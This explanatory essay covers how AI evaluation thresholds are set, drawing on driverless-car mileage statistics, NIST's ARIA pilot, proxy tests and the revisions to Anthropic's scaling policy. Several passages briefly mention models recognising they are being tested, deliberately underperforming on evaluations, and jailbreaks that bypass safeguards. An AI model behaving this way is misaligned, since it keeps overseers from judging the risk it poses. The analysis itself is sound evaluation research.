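# Calibrating AI evaluation thresholds when field testing is risky and tested systems may adapt

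## What an evaluation threshold is and why it is hard to place

An evaluation threshold is a test result, set in advance, at which a decision about an AI system changes. A developer may release the system as planned if its result is below the threshold, but must hold it back, restrict who can use it or add safeguards if the result is at or above it. Developers write such thresholds into their safety policies, and legislators have begun to write them into law. The test may be a set of questions on virology, a mock computer network for the system to break into, or a stretch of driving. A threshold is useful only to the extent that the test result is related to the harm the system would go on to do, and the people who set thresholds mostly do not know how the two are related.

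### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, sort AI thresholds by what they measure. A compute threshold limits the computation used to train a system, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs. The EU's AI Act, for example, counts a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A capability threshold is a limit on what a system can do, such as helping someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon. A risk threshold is a limit on how likely and how severe harm may be. AI developers had not set any risk thresholds when Koessler and colleagues wrote, so their examples come from older industries. American aviation rules allow a failure that prevents safe flight and landing at most once in a billion flight-hours.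 In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

Compute is the least direct indicator of harm. A developer can count it easily and can forecast it before training starts, but it affects harm only through the capabilities it tends to produce. Capabilities are a more direct indicator, but they don't account for who gets hold of the system or how well their targets can defend themselves. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) points out that the same capability may be a manageable risk in one setting and an intolerable one in another. Risk is what everyone cares about, but nobody can yet estimate it reliably for AI.

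Koessler and colleagues therefore want compute thresholds to be a first filter that picks out systems that deserve a closer look, and capability thresholds to trigger the safeguards. Risk thresholds would mainly help set the capability thresholds. To do this, someone states how much risk is acceptable, draws up a risk model (a map of the paths from a capability to a harm), and finds the level of capability at which the estimated risk passes the limit.

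In practice, those steps have largely been skipped. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), capability thresholds are the usual kind, and they tend to capture whether harm is possible while neglecting the surrounding conditions that make it more or less likely. Koessler and colleagues note that a threshold that ignores likelihood may be too strict, because other obstacles might have stopped the harm anyway.

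Most capability thresholds are also stated in words rather than numbers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found one threshold with a fairly precise quantity in the policy of the developer Anthropic, for a dramatic acceleration of AI research, but no indication of how Anthropic would measure that quantity. Somebody still has to turn a phrase like "significantly help" into a score on a particular test, and that score is the evaluation threshold.

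### Calibration, false alarms and misses

Calibration means placing a threshold by checking how test results correspond to what happens in real use. In an invented example, ten systems took the same test and then went into use, where four proved harmful and six harmless. A regulator then uses these records to compare two rules, one that holds back every system scoring 30 or more and one that holds back every system scoring 60 or more.

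| Test score | In use | Cut-off at 30 | Cut-off at 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | harmless | release | release |
| 18 | harmless | release | release |
| 27 | harmless | release | release |
| 35 | harmful | hold | release (miss) |
| 44 | harmless | hold (false alarm) | release |
| 53 | harmless | hold (false alarm) | release |
| 62 | harmful | hold | hold |
| 70 | harmless | hold (false alarm) | hold (false alarm) |
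| 78 | harmful | hold | hold |
| 91 | harmful | hold | hold |

A false alarm is a harmless system held back, and a miss is a harmful system let through. The cut-off at 30 produces three false alarms and no misses, while the cut-off at 60 produces one of each. If the two errors are equally bad, 60 is better because it produces fewer of them. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the errors at 30 add up to 3 and those at 60 to 11, so 30 is better. The two cut-offs tie when a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm. Further testing cannot settle what that ratio should be, because it depends on how much delay and lost benefit people will accept to avoid a given harm.

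The case for the lower cut-off also depends on a single row. If the system with a score of 35 had proved harmless, the cut-off at 60 would have had no misses and one false alarm, compared with four false alarms for the lower cut-off, and it would have been the better choice however the two kinds of error were weighted. Real data on rare harms are often this sparse, and it takes a great many trials to put a bound on the rate of a rare failure.

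This regulator is lucky to have the "In use" column, because filling it in required someone to release four harmful systems. Had the cut-off been 30 from the start, seven of the ten systems would never have gone into use, and nobody would have learnt that three of those seven were harmless. A strict threshold therefore prevents the regulator from getting evidence that the threshold is too strict.

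Test scores can also become misleading. Suppose a developer retrains the system that scored 62, so that it now scores 25 but behaves the same in use. It now passes, although the cut-off is still 30. Adaptation here means any change in a tested system, or in its developer's choices, that alters what a test result means. Some adaptation is strategic. Ziosi and colleagues warn that companies may game thresholds to reduce their regulatory burden, and a model may show evaluation awareness, meaning it recognises that it is being tested. But much of the mismatch between scores and behaviour in use is not strategic. Evaluators may give a system fewer attempts, less computing time or poorer tools than its users later will, in which case the score understates what the system can do in use.

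An evaluation threshold is hard to place because calibrating it requires outcomes from actual use, which may cause the harm the threshold is meant to prevent. The system in use may also differ from the one that was tested.

### Low-stakes testing in NIST's ARIA pilot

One response is to collect outcomes where little is at stake. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) did so in a pilot called ARIA 0.1. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organisations submitted seven applications, which NIST tested at three levels. In model testing, a script sends the application a fixed list of prompts. In red teaming, people try to make it break its guardrails, the rules on what it may and may not tell a user. In field testing, people use it for an ordinary task. Red teaming took place in September and October 2024, and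 *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) records that any adult resident of the United States could enrol in the qualifying round.

Outside the pilot, field testing means any testing of a system with real users, real surroundings or live external systems, so a trial of a driverless car on a public road counts too. It is useful because people do things that no test-writer foresaw. *Reality Check* (2025) adds a technical advantage: when thousands of testers make up their own questions, those questions are less likely to have been in the system's training data. The same paper describes field tests as running in a controlled and protected environment, which is a fair description for chatbots that plan trips but fits cars or software that attacks networks much less well.

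NIST kept the stakes low by choosing scenarios that stand in for more serious risks. In TV Spoilers, an application must discuss a series without giving away the plot, which stands in for protecting privileged information such as private data. In Meal Planner, it must respect a person's diet, which stands in for the risks of personalisation, including harmful bias. In Pathfinder, it must give correct travel information and routes, which stands in for the risk of stating falsehoods confidently. An application violated a guardrail if it released prohibited content or withheld permitted content, so NIST was looking for something like misses and false alarms within each conversation.

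The pilot report, which NIST (2025) published in November 2025, includes example risk scores on a scale with a maximum of 10, where higher is worse. One meal-planning application scored 6.30 in model testing, 3.39 in red teaming and 2.80 in field testing. A spoiler application scored 2.29, 3.55 and 4.29 on the same three kinds of test. A threshold of 4 would have stopped the meal planner after model testing but cleared it after field testing, and would have done the reverse for the spoiler application. These scores are weak evidence, since each kind of test draws on partly different questions. *Branching Out* (2025), which sets out the scoring method, does not use the scores to rank models because they do not yet account for measurement uncertainty. Even so, the scores show why a threshold set for one kind of test cannot simply be applied to another.

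NIST set no threshold, at 4 or anywhere else. Its evaluations can inform an organisation's decisions, but the agency "does not define measurement thresholds" (Schwartz, Waters and colleagues, 2024, *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document*). NIST's more recent draft guidance, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), likewise gives organisations a method for building assessments around their own objectives. Whoever uses the results chooses the threshold and the ratio of costs behind it.

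### What a proxy test has to assume

NIST could invite the public to try to extract a television spoiler because revealing one harms nobody. The spoiler task is a proxy test, a safe or easily run task that stands in for a dangerous or rare event. An application that withholds the ending of a television series may still reveal a patient's records. Schwartz and colleagues left it to each round of ARIA to establish how good a stand-in the task is.

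*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists the assumptions that must hold for a proxy test to justify a release. Evaluators must have thought of every route by which the system could cause harm. Success at the proxy must be necessary for success at the dangerous task, because otherwise a system could fail the proxy and still do the dangerous task another way. Evaluators must also have drawn out the system's full ability, since a weak attempt yields a false negative, in which a capable system looks incapable. All of these assumptions guard against missing a dangerous system. A proxy that satisfies them can still raise false alarms by flagging systems that can do the proxy task but could never do the dangerous one.

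Barnett and Thiergart think the assumptions are easier to defend for human misuse than for harm a system causes on its own initiative. When testing for misuse, evaluators can give themselves an advantage, for instance by testing a version without safety training while the public gets only monitored access. They have no such margin when the system itself initiates the harm. They would have to elicit close to the full extent of its abilities, and the system might find routes that no human would think of, or deliberately underperform.

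A proxy test can also give early warning about systems that do not exist yet. Evaluators look for a precursor, a lesser ability that should appear before the dangerous one, and stop development when they see it. This approach also assumes that the precursor is a prerequisite, that evaluators track everything that contributes to capability, and that their forecasts are accurate. It depends most on the gap between the precursor and the dangerous ability being wide enough, and testing being frequent enough, for someone to see the warning in time.

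Suppose a developer tests its systems after 1, 4 and 16 units of training computation. If the precursor appears at 5 units and the dangerous ability at 15, the test at 4 finds neither and the test at 16 finds both. Another test at 8 units would have caught the precursor first, but only a developer who already knew the size of the gap between the two abilities could be sure that 8 was soon enough. According to Barnett and Thiergart, no method exists for predicting how large the gap is, or whether there is one. The two abilities might arrive together if both depend on a third factor.

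They conclude that regulators should require developers to state and justify these assumptions, and should halt development where the justification falls short. The list of assumptions is useful even to readers who reject that remedy. Halting whenever an assumption lacks proof means treating a missed danger as far worse than a false alarm. That may well be right for catastrophic harms, but it is a judgement about how bad each error would be, and it does not follow from the list.

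### The cases

The statistics are plainest for driverless cars, because crashes and kilometres can be counted and the open question is how much driving a threshold needs. Anthropic's scaling policy left some thresholds unset until better evidence existed. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) tries to derive thresholds for misuse from expected harm, though some of its inputs still await experts' estimates. In 2026 several cyber evaluations that began as contained tests reached real systems and became unplanned field tests. Comparing models under test and in production helps establish whether a score describes the system people use. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures ability by the length of the tasks a model can complete, and has had to revise that measure. Simulating a release is one way to predict failure rates before anyone uses the system. Legislators have written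 laws that postpone their own thresholds or provide for revising them.

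## Driverless cars and the amount of road evidence a threshold needs

Companies have run driverless cars on public streets for years, so there is data from actual use, and the safety record of human drivers is an obvious threshold. But deaths are so rare per mile driven that a fleet must drive a very long way before its record shows whether its death rate is above or below that threshold.

### What a clean record proves

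Suppose a car has the same small probability p of a failure in every mile, and that what happens in one mile has no bearing on the next. The chance of driving n miles without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. A long clean run is unlikely if p is high, so it counts as evidence that p is low. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p. So np ≈ 3, and the upper limit is

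p ≈ 3/n

The same reasoning applies to systems other than cars. A chatbot that completes 300 independent trials without a failure may still fail about 1% of the time.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study for the American research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to road deaths. American traffic crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Setting 3/n equal to that rate gives about 275 million miles driven without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's fleet, the forerunner of Waymo, drove about 1.3 million miles autonomously between 2009 and 2015.

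After one death, the upper limit rises to about 4.7/n, so the fleet needs about 435 million miles to show the same thing. After two deaths, it needs about 578 million.

Many good cars would also fail the clean-record rule. A car exactly as safe as human drivers would be involved in three deaths on average over 275 million miles, with only a 5% chance of none. A car twice as safe would pass about 22% of the time, and even a car ten times as safe would fail about one time in four. In the terms used for the invented regulator, the rule has a low rate of misses but a very high rate of false alarms.

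### Why small improvements take billions of miles

A fairer test would allow some deaths and measure whether the death rate is lower than that of human drivers. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a car whose true death rate is 20% below the human rate would have to drive about 11 billion miles to demonstrate the improvement. They accepted a 5% chance of approving a car that is no better and a 20% chance of missing the improvement.

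Over that distance, we would expect about 124 deaths with human drivers at the 2013 rate and about 99 with the better car. Counts of rare, independent events vary by roughly their square root, which is about 10 here, so the gap of 25 deaths is about two and a half times the random variation. Over 275 million miles, the expected counts would be 3.0 and 2.4, too close to tell the two drivers apart.

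The gap in deaths between a safer car and human drivers grows in proportion to the miles driven, but random variation grows only in proportion to the square root of the miles. Detecting an improvement half as large therefore takes roughly four times as many miles. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, a car that halves the death rate needs about 1.1 billion miles to show it, and one that lowers the rate by 5% needs 215 billion.

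These figures are based on a known, constant human death rate, which makes the test look better than it is. The American road death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so a car that is safer than human drivers in one decade could be less safe than human drivers in the next.

About 99 people would die during an 11-billion-mile test of a car that really is 20% safer than human drivers. The test would save about 25 lives if those miles replaced human driving, but if the cars drove them only to gather evidence, all 99 deaths would be additional.

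### Counting injuries and crashes instead

The usual way out is to count something more frequent. Kalra and Paddock give the miles needed for three outcomes:

| What the fleet must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77 per 100 million) | Reported crashes (190 per 100 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no worse than the human one, from a record with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
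| Its own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Counting crashes that cause serious injury or worse is a compromise between frequency and severity. In December 2025, Waymo, the largest American operator, reported on its safety page a rate of 0.01 such crashes per million miles, against a human benchmark of 0.21. By the 3/n rule, about 14 million miles without such a crash would be enough to put the rate below that benchmark.

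Each of these counts is a proxy for deaths, and relies on minor and deadly crashes declining together. American drivers have about 174 reported crashes for every death, but driverless cars could have a different ratio. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared the mix of crash types in federal reports on automated cars with the mix among human drivers, using a language model to sort the written accounts. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times the human share, depending on which incidents counted as reportable, and the share of single-vehicle crashes was 0.19 to 0.56 times. With a different mix of crashes, automated cars may well have a different number of deaths per crash, but these figures don't show whether it is higher or lower.

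Injury counts are also a weak measure because many driverless cars are empty. Jang found nobody aboard in 52% of driverless crashes. Injuries occurred in 28% of the automated cars' crashes and 66% of the human drivers', but leaving out the empty cars removed about 42% of that gap. The lower count is real, since an empty car has no passenger to injure, but it will rise as more of the cars carry passengers, however well they drive.

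### Simulation

Driving systems can be tested in simulation without injuring anyone. *TeraSim* (2025) presents a traffic simulator and uses it to estimate a crash rate for Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system. About 6,000 simulated episodes gave a rate of 4.16 crashes per thousand miles, roughly 2,000 times the paper's figure for the average human driver.

A gap that large would have shown up within a few thousand miles on any road, so the run is weak evidence of whether the simulator could distinguish a car slightly better than a human from one slightly worse. The developers also gave the planning software the true positions of everything around the car, so the test could not detect a failure to recognise a pedestrian. A developer can use simulation to find faults and rule out bad systems before they reach the street, but someone has to check a simulated crash rate against road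 data before it can be used as a threshold.

### Staged exposure

Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot studies before widespread use. This is a form of staged exposure, in which each step of deployment depends on the record of the previous one. Waymo's driverless mileage grew this way. In Phoenix it rose from 74,000 miles in 2020 to 20.9 million in 2024, and in San Francisco and Los Angeles it later grew from similarly low levels.

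Operators can use the 3/n bound to judge how fast the test stages can safely grow. After n clean miles, the failure rate is probably below 3/n per mile, so another n miles should bring at most about three failures. If the operator instead drives ten times as far in the next stage, that limit rises to about thirty. Doubling the total distance at each stage doubles the evidence while keeping the worst plausible number of failures per stage constant. Whether three failures are acceptable depends on how severe they are, since they could be dented bumpers or deaths.

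Early stages are also better at revealing danger than at establishing safety. Three million miles without a death only put an upper limit on the fleet's death rate of about 90 times the human rate, which is almost no reassurance. But a fleet as safe as human drivers would have only about a 3% chance of a death in that distance, so a death would be a strong sign that the fleet is less safe than they are.

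For both Uber and Cruise, a single crash in the early stages of driverless cars outweighed whatever their mileage had shown. In Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, an Uber development vehicle struck and killed a pedestrian. In October 2023, a collision with another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, and the Cruise car dragged the pedestrian, probably adding to the injuries. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), which bases its accounts of both crashes on reports by federal safety agencies, states that the two were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down the programmes. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) had warned that a backlash against an unready technology might stop the whole industry, but Waymo kept expanding.

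### The Waymo record

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025), a peer-reviewed Waymo paper, covers 56.7 million miles with nobody behind the wheel. It sorts crashes into eleven types, and the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. An earlier Waymo paper on 7.1 million miles put crashes with any reported injury 80% below the human benchmark and police-reported crashes 55% below it.

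Teoh and colleagues work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which is independent of Waymo, and their study is a preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed. Their main difficulty was that operators of automated cars and human drivers report different things. Federal rules required the operators to report almost any physical contact, while people often fail to report real crashes. More than half of American crashes in 2019, and about a third of those with injuries, were never reported to the police. The researchers therefore read the account of each incident between July 2021 and December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, leaving aside the car's expensive sensors and company branding. Two of the three researchers had to agree, and all three discussed the remaining cases.

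Waymo's cars had 64 reportable crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 900,509 police-reported crashes in about 222 billion miles, according to Collision Repair Mag. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 and 4.06 crashes per million miles, which makes Waymo's 68% lower. Kalra and Paddock's formula for random variation in a crash count gives a 95% interval for Waymo's rate of roughly 0.97 to 1.59 crashes per million miles, or 61% to 76% below the human rate.

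The interval covers only chance variation and assumes that the researchers' judgements are correct. But those judgements would have to be badly wrong to overturn the result. At the human rate, there would have been about 203 crashes in 50 million miles, so the three readers would have had to miss about 139 for the cars' rate to be the same.

The results vary by city. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports crash rates lower than those of human drivers by 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin. The Austin result means very little because Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there, and human drivers would have about two crashes over that distance at their overall rate. The smaller reduction in San Francisco is harder to dismiss, although Streetsblog (2026) suggests that uneven police reporting may explain some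 of it.

### Objections to the human benchmark

The crash count depends on accounts that the operators write. Jang's language model read such accounts and classed 17.9% of crashes with a deployed airbag as not reportable because the text never mentioned the airbag. Teoh and colleagues guarded against that omission by counting every crash for which the federal data recorded an airbag deployment, but they had no similar check for vague descriptions of damage.

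Streetsblog calls the human record far too low a bar, and the average it reflects includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Alcohol was a factor in 41% of fatal crashes in the figures Kalra and Paddock used. If a regulator excluded all of those crashes and kept the mileage the same, the benchmark would drop to about 0.64 deaths per 100 million miles, and the distance required without a death would rise from 275 million miles to about 466 million. In *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, the chief executive of the Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents state road-safety offices, objects instead that people have expected driverless cars to be flawless while accepting the human record.

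Both complaints are about where the threshold should be. Crash data cannot settle that, but they can show whether a result holds up against a stricter benchmark. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, in which bodily-injury claims were 92% below those of the general driving population. They were still 90% below those of people driving recent cars with modern driver-assistance systems, so the age of other people's cars explains very little of Waymo's advantage.

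The result's narrow scope is a more serious limit. The comparison covers only Waymo, because no other company published enough mileage data to calculate a rate. It also leaves out freeways, where Waymo ran no driverless cars during the IIHS study period. A favourable record for one careful operator on city streets does not justify lowering the threshold for its competitors.

### What happens to old miles after a software update

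Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Waymo claimed 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers over 271 million miles. That is close to RAND's 275 million. Even if nobody had died, the total would not meet the bound, because the derivation assumes the same p in every mile and Waymo's cars have changed over that distance.

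In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to an engineering mailing list, Koopman (2025) points out that every software update, which may come weekly, and every change in where the cars operate could invalidate earlier experience. If every update did so, road evidence would be nearly worthless. RAND's hypothetical fleet would go through 650 weekly versions in its 12.5 years, each driven about 423,000 miles. If one version had no deaths in those miles, the upper limit on its death rate would still be 650 times the human rate.

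Most updates leave most of the software alone, so hardly anyone would completely discard the miles driven on the old version, but it is hard to decide how much they should count. Suppose a company has driven 100 million miles on its old version and 5 million on the new one, all without a death. The upper limit on the new version's death rate is about 2.9 per 100 million miles if the old miles count in full, 5.5 if they count for half and 60 if they count for nothing. The weight has to come from an engineering argument about what the update changed, because no statistical rule supplies it, and simulations of known hazards are needed to check that the new version still handles them.

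This kind of adaptation need not be strategic. It may also make the car safer, in which case the old record understates how safe the current version is.

People outside the company have little data for calculating the crash rate of a particular software version. The federal Standing General Order requires operators to report crashes, but no national rule requires them to report mileage. Waymo volunteered mileage figures for the IIHS comparison, but they are broken down by city and year, not by software version. Since June 2025, the order's reporting criteria have also been closer to those for police-reported crashes, so a fall in reported incidents after that date may reflect the new rules rather than better driving.

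Kalra and Paddock propose regulation designed to be revised. Pilot studies would produce evidence, and regulators would review it on a schedule and change safety requirements in response. For software updates, this would mean reopening the safety case when the software changes substantially instead of treating approval as permanent.

### How much safer a car should be before release

In *The Enemy of Good*, a RAND report published a year after *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and David Groves asked where the threshold should be. They compared releasing driverless cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer, and estimated deaths under hundreds of possible futures. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* quotes them as finding that early release saved more lives in the short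 term in nearly all conditions, and in the long term in every combination they explored. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* estimates that early release could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years.

A 10% improvement in safety could not save that many lives by itself. At the 2013 rate, about 980,000 Americans would die on the roads in 30 years, and cars 10% safer would prevent at most 98,000 of those deaths, even if they replaced every other vehicle on the first day. The rest of the saving has to come from cars that spread widely and keep improving after release. Early release may speed up that improvement because the cars learn from use, but it may also provoke the backlash that RAND feared, which would stop the improvement. The case for the lower threshold depends on which effect is larger, and so far one company's programme has grown and two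 companies' programmes have closed after a crash.

The recommended threshold is also impossible to check by counting deaths. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, it would take about 51 billion miles to show a 10% improvement in the death rate, and nearly 300 million to show the same improvement in reported crashes. A regulator who adopted this threshold would in practice have to use minor crashes as a proxy, or wait for a car so much better than human drivers that the difference shows early. Waymo's reported reductions are large enough to show early.

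Others reply to *The Enemy of Good* that a total of lives saved leaves out who bears the risk. Passengers choose to get into a driverless car, but the pedestrians hit by the Uber and Cruise vehicles did not choose to take part. Pedestrians never agreed to drunk drivers either, and a car that lowers the risk for everybody on the street arguably wrongs nobody by being there, but this defense works only once somebody has shown that the risk is lower. Nobody knows that during the first few million miles, when people outside the car are helping to produce the evidence without having been asked.

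The answer also requires the risk to fall for each group, because a car could be safer on average but more dangerous for cyclists. Waymo's safety page reports 86% fewer injury crashes involving cyclists and 82% fewer involving motorcyclists. That is about 9 cyclist crashes where the benchmark predicts 65, and about 8 motorcycle crashes where it predicts 44. Splitting the record by group makes every count smaller, so a threshold that protects each group needs more miles than one set for the average.

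## Anthropic's scaling policy and the thresholds it left open

Kalra and Paddock wanted regulators to revise the safety requirements for driverless cars as pilot studies produced evidence. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has applied a similar principle in its safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, since September 2023. The policy set some thresholds at once and deferred others until the company knew more about the models they would apply to. The July 2026 version is the ninth, and it is now fairly clear what happened to the deferred thresholds.

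### If-then commitments

The policy began as a set of if-then commitments. If a model reached a stated capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would apply stricter safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL, and reserved ASL-3 for models more capable than those it had in 2023. If a model needed safeguards that were not ready, Anthropic had to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", according to the original wording quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

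People who disagree about AI can still agree on a conditional promise like this, because it requires nothing until its condition is met. But someone has to specify both the condition and the promised step in advance. In its post announcing version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic (2026) explains that in 2023 it could describe ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but found it much harder to specify safeguards for models several generations away. It therefore left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, and hoped to fill them in once it better understood what such models could do.

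Anthropic originally committed to defining the evaluations for each level by the time it developed models at the level below. It withdrew that commitment in March 2025 because, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), capability thresholds do not fall naturally into discrete levels. It promised instead to reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. In May 2025 it applied ASL-3 safeguards to a model for the first time, which is roughly when the ASL-4 evaluations would have been due under the old commitment.

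Early versions also had a safety margin. Anthropic was to test a model each time its effective compute (training computation adjusted for better methods) had grown fourfold, and to keep a sixfold buffer between current models and a dangerous capability. Even a model that had grown fourfold since its last test would then need another 1.5-fold increase to reach that capability. The buffer would address Barnett and Thiergart's worry about abilities that arrive between two tests, provided that someone can predict what six times the compute will bring. Anthropic (2026) records on its policy page that it had not designed its evaluations in one domain to establish the buffer, and that its techniques could not give confident predictions of one. It dropped the figure in version 2.0.

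| Version | In force from | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Detailed ASL-2 and ASL-3, higher levels left open |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | New threshold for AI research, no fixed buffer, no prespecified tests |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | New threshold for weapons work by state programmes, two separate AI research thresholds, no deadline for defining the next level |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Narrower ASL-3 security standard |
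| 3.0 | February 2026 | Complete rewrite, with no list of safeguards for future levels |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clearer definition of the AI research threshold |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | More power over external review for Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | New definition of the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | AI research threshold revised again |

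### The undefined levels and the missing cyber threshold

Anthropic never defined ASL-4 or ASL-5 in the form it had planned. It still uses the term ASL-3 for safeguards that are in place, but it now considers a fixed list of controls too rigid for future models. Another reason was the difficulty of meeting the higher levels. According to a RAND report that Anthropic cites, no one can currently secure model weights against top-priority operations by the most capable state attackers. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels so that it would easily comply, but it rejected that option because it would undermine the intended spirit of the policy.

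Postponing a threshold is supposed to give its author time to learn about the risk. But the author also learns how burdensome compliance will be, and that knowledge is hard to ignore when setting the threshold.

Anthropic left the threshold for cyber attacks unsettled. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), it treated it as unclear what level of cyber capability should call for stronger safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has no cyber threshold. Version 3.4 has four thresholds, covering known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. It still has none for cyber attacks, although Anthropic's cyber evaluations had by then reached real organisations' systems. Anthropic had not set a date for settling the cyber threshold or specified what evidence would settle it, so it broke no rule by dropping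 the question.

### The precautionary trigger of May 2025

Anthropic had defined the biological threshold for ASL-3 in words, and in May 2025 it could not determine whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed it. It activated the ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer show that the model was below the threshold. This is a precautionary trigger, meaning that the developer applies safeguards when it cannot rule out that the model has crossed the threshold.

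The main new safeguards were classifiers, separate models that read users' requests and Claude's replies and block dangerous content. Anthropic says the policy pushed it to build increasingly accurate classifiers, and that some other companies have since introduced similar defences against biological misuse. It calls the cost to the company "reasonable" but gives no figure.

The classifiers did not cover all traffic, however. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* draws on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which disclosed that the classifiers had not run on contractors' traffic from May 2025 to April 2026. Few contractors are likely to be would-be terrorists, so the lapse may have done no harm. But for eleven months contractors could get unfiltered answers, which the statement "ASL-3 is active" did not reveal.

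Anthropic also narrowed its ASL-3 security standard. Version 2.2 of the policy no longer required the standard to stop sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal the model's weights. Anthropic argued that the biological threat came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that they were more likely to get one through a universal jailbreak (a general method of bypassing the safeguards) than through theft. That may be correct, but Anthropic made the change only in the month it first applied the standard.

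A precautionary trigger in effect lowers the threshold to the lowest capability at which doubt begins. This means fewer misses but more false alarms, which is sensible when the safeguards impose little burden and the harm would be enormous. The tradeoff looks much worse when the required step is to stop training, which may be why Anthropic found the approach workable for ASL-3 but doubted it would work for higher levels.

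### The zone of ambiguity and the wet-lab trial

Anthropic describes a "zone of ambiguity" in which it can show neither that a model is safe nor that it is dangerous. Its main example is biology. Its models pass most of the tests that are quick and easy to run, so Anthropic can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low. But the results don't show that the risk is high either, because a model that passes a written virology test may still be unable to guide a beginner through months of laboratory work. Anthropic therefore supported an extensive wet-lab trial, in which people do hands-on laboratory work, but found the results ambiguous too.

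In February 2026, the month Anthropic described this problem, Hong and colleagues published a trial of the same kind, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt laboratory tasks either with help from mid-2025 AI models or with the internet but no AI help. Together, the tasks modelled the work of producing a virus from genetic material, so the trial was itself a proxy test. The main endpoint was completing the whole sequence of tasks, which 4 of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) and 5 of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%) did.

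So few people succeeded that the result is very uncertain. The usual approximation, which is rough for counts this small, gives a 95% interval for the difference that runs from about 9 percentage points fewer completions with AI to about 6 points more. At the upper end, the AI group's rate would be nearly double the internet group's. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true doubling, the researchers would have needed about 320 people in each group, four times as many as they had. Road deaths posed the same problem for driverless cars, and the remedy in both cases is to count something that happens more often.

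Hong and colleagues pooled results for the individual tasks and estimated that a novice with AI help was about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The models may have made novices a quarter less likely to succeed or more than twice as likely. This uncertainty compounds over a sequence of tasks. If a project needed three tasks, and the same ratio applied independently to each, the ratio for the whole project would be about 2.7, ranging from 0.4 to 18.

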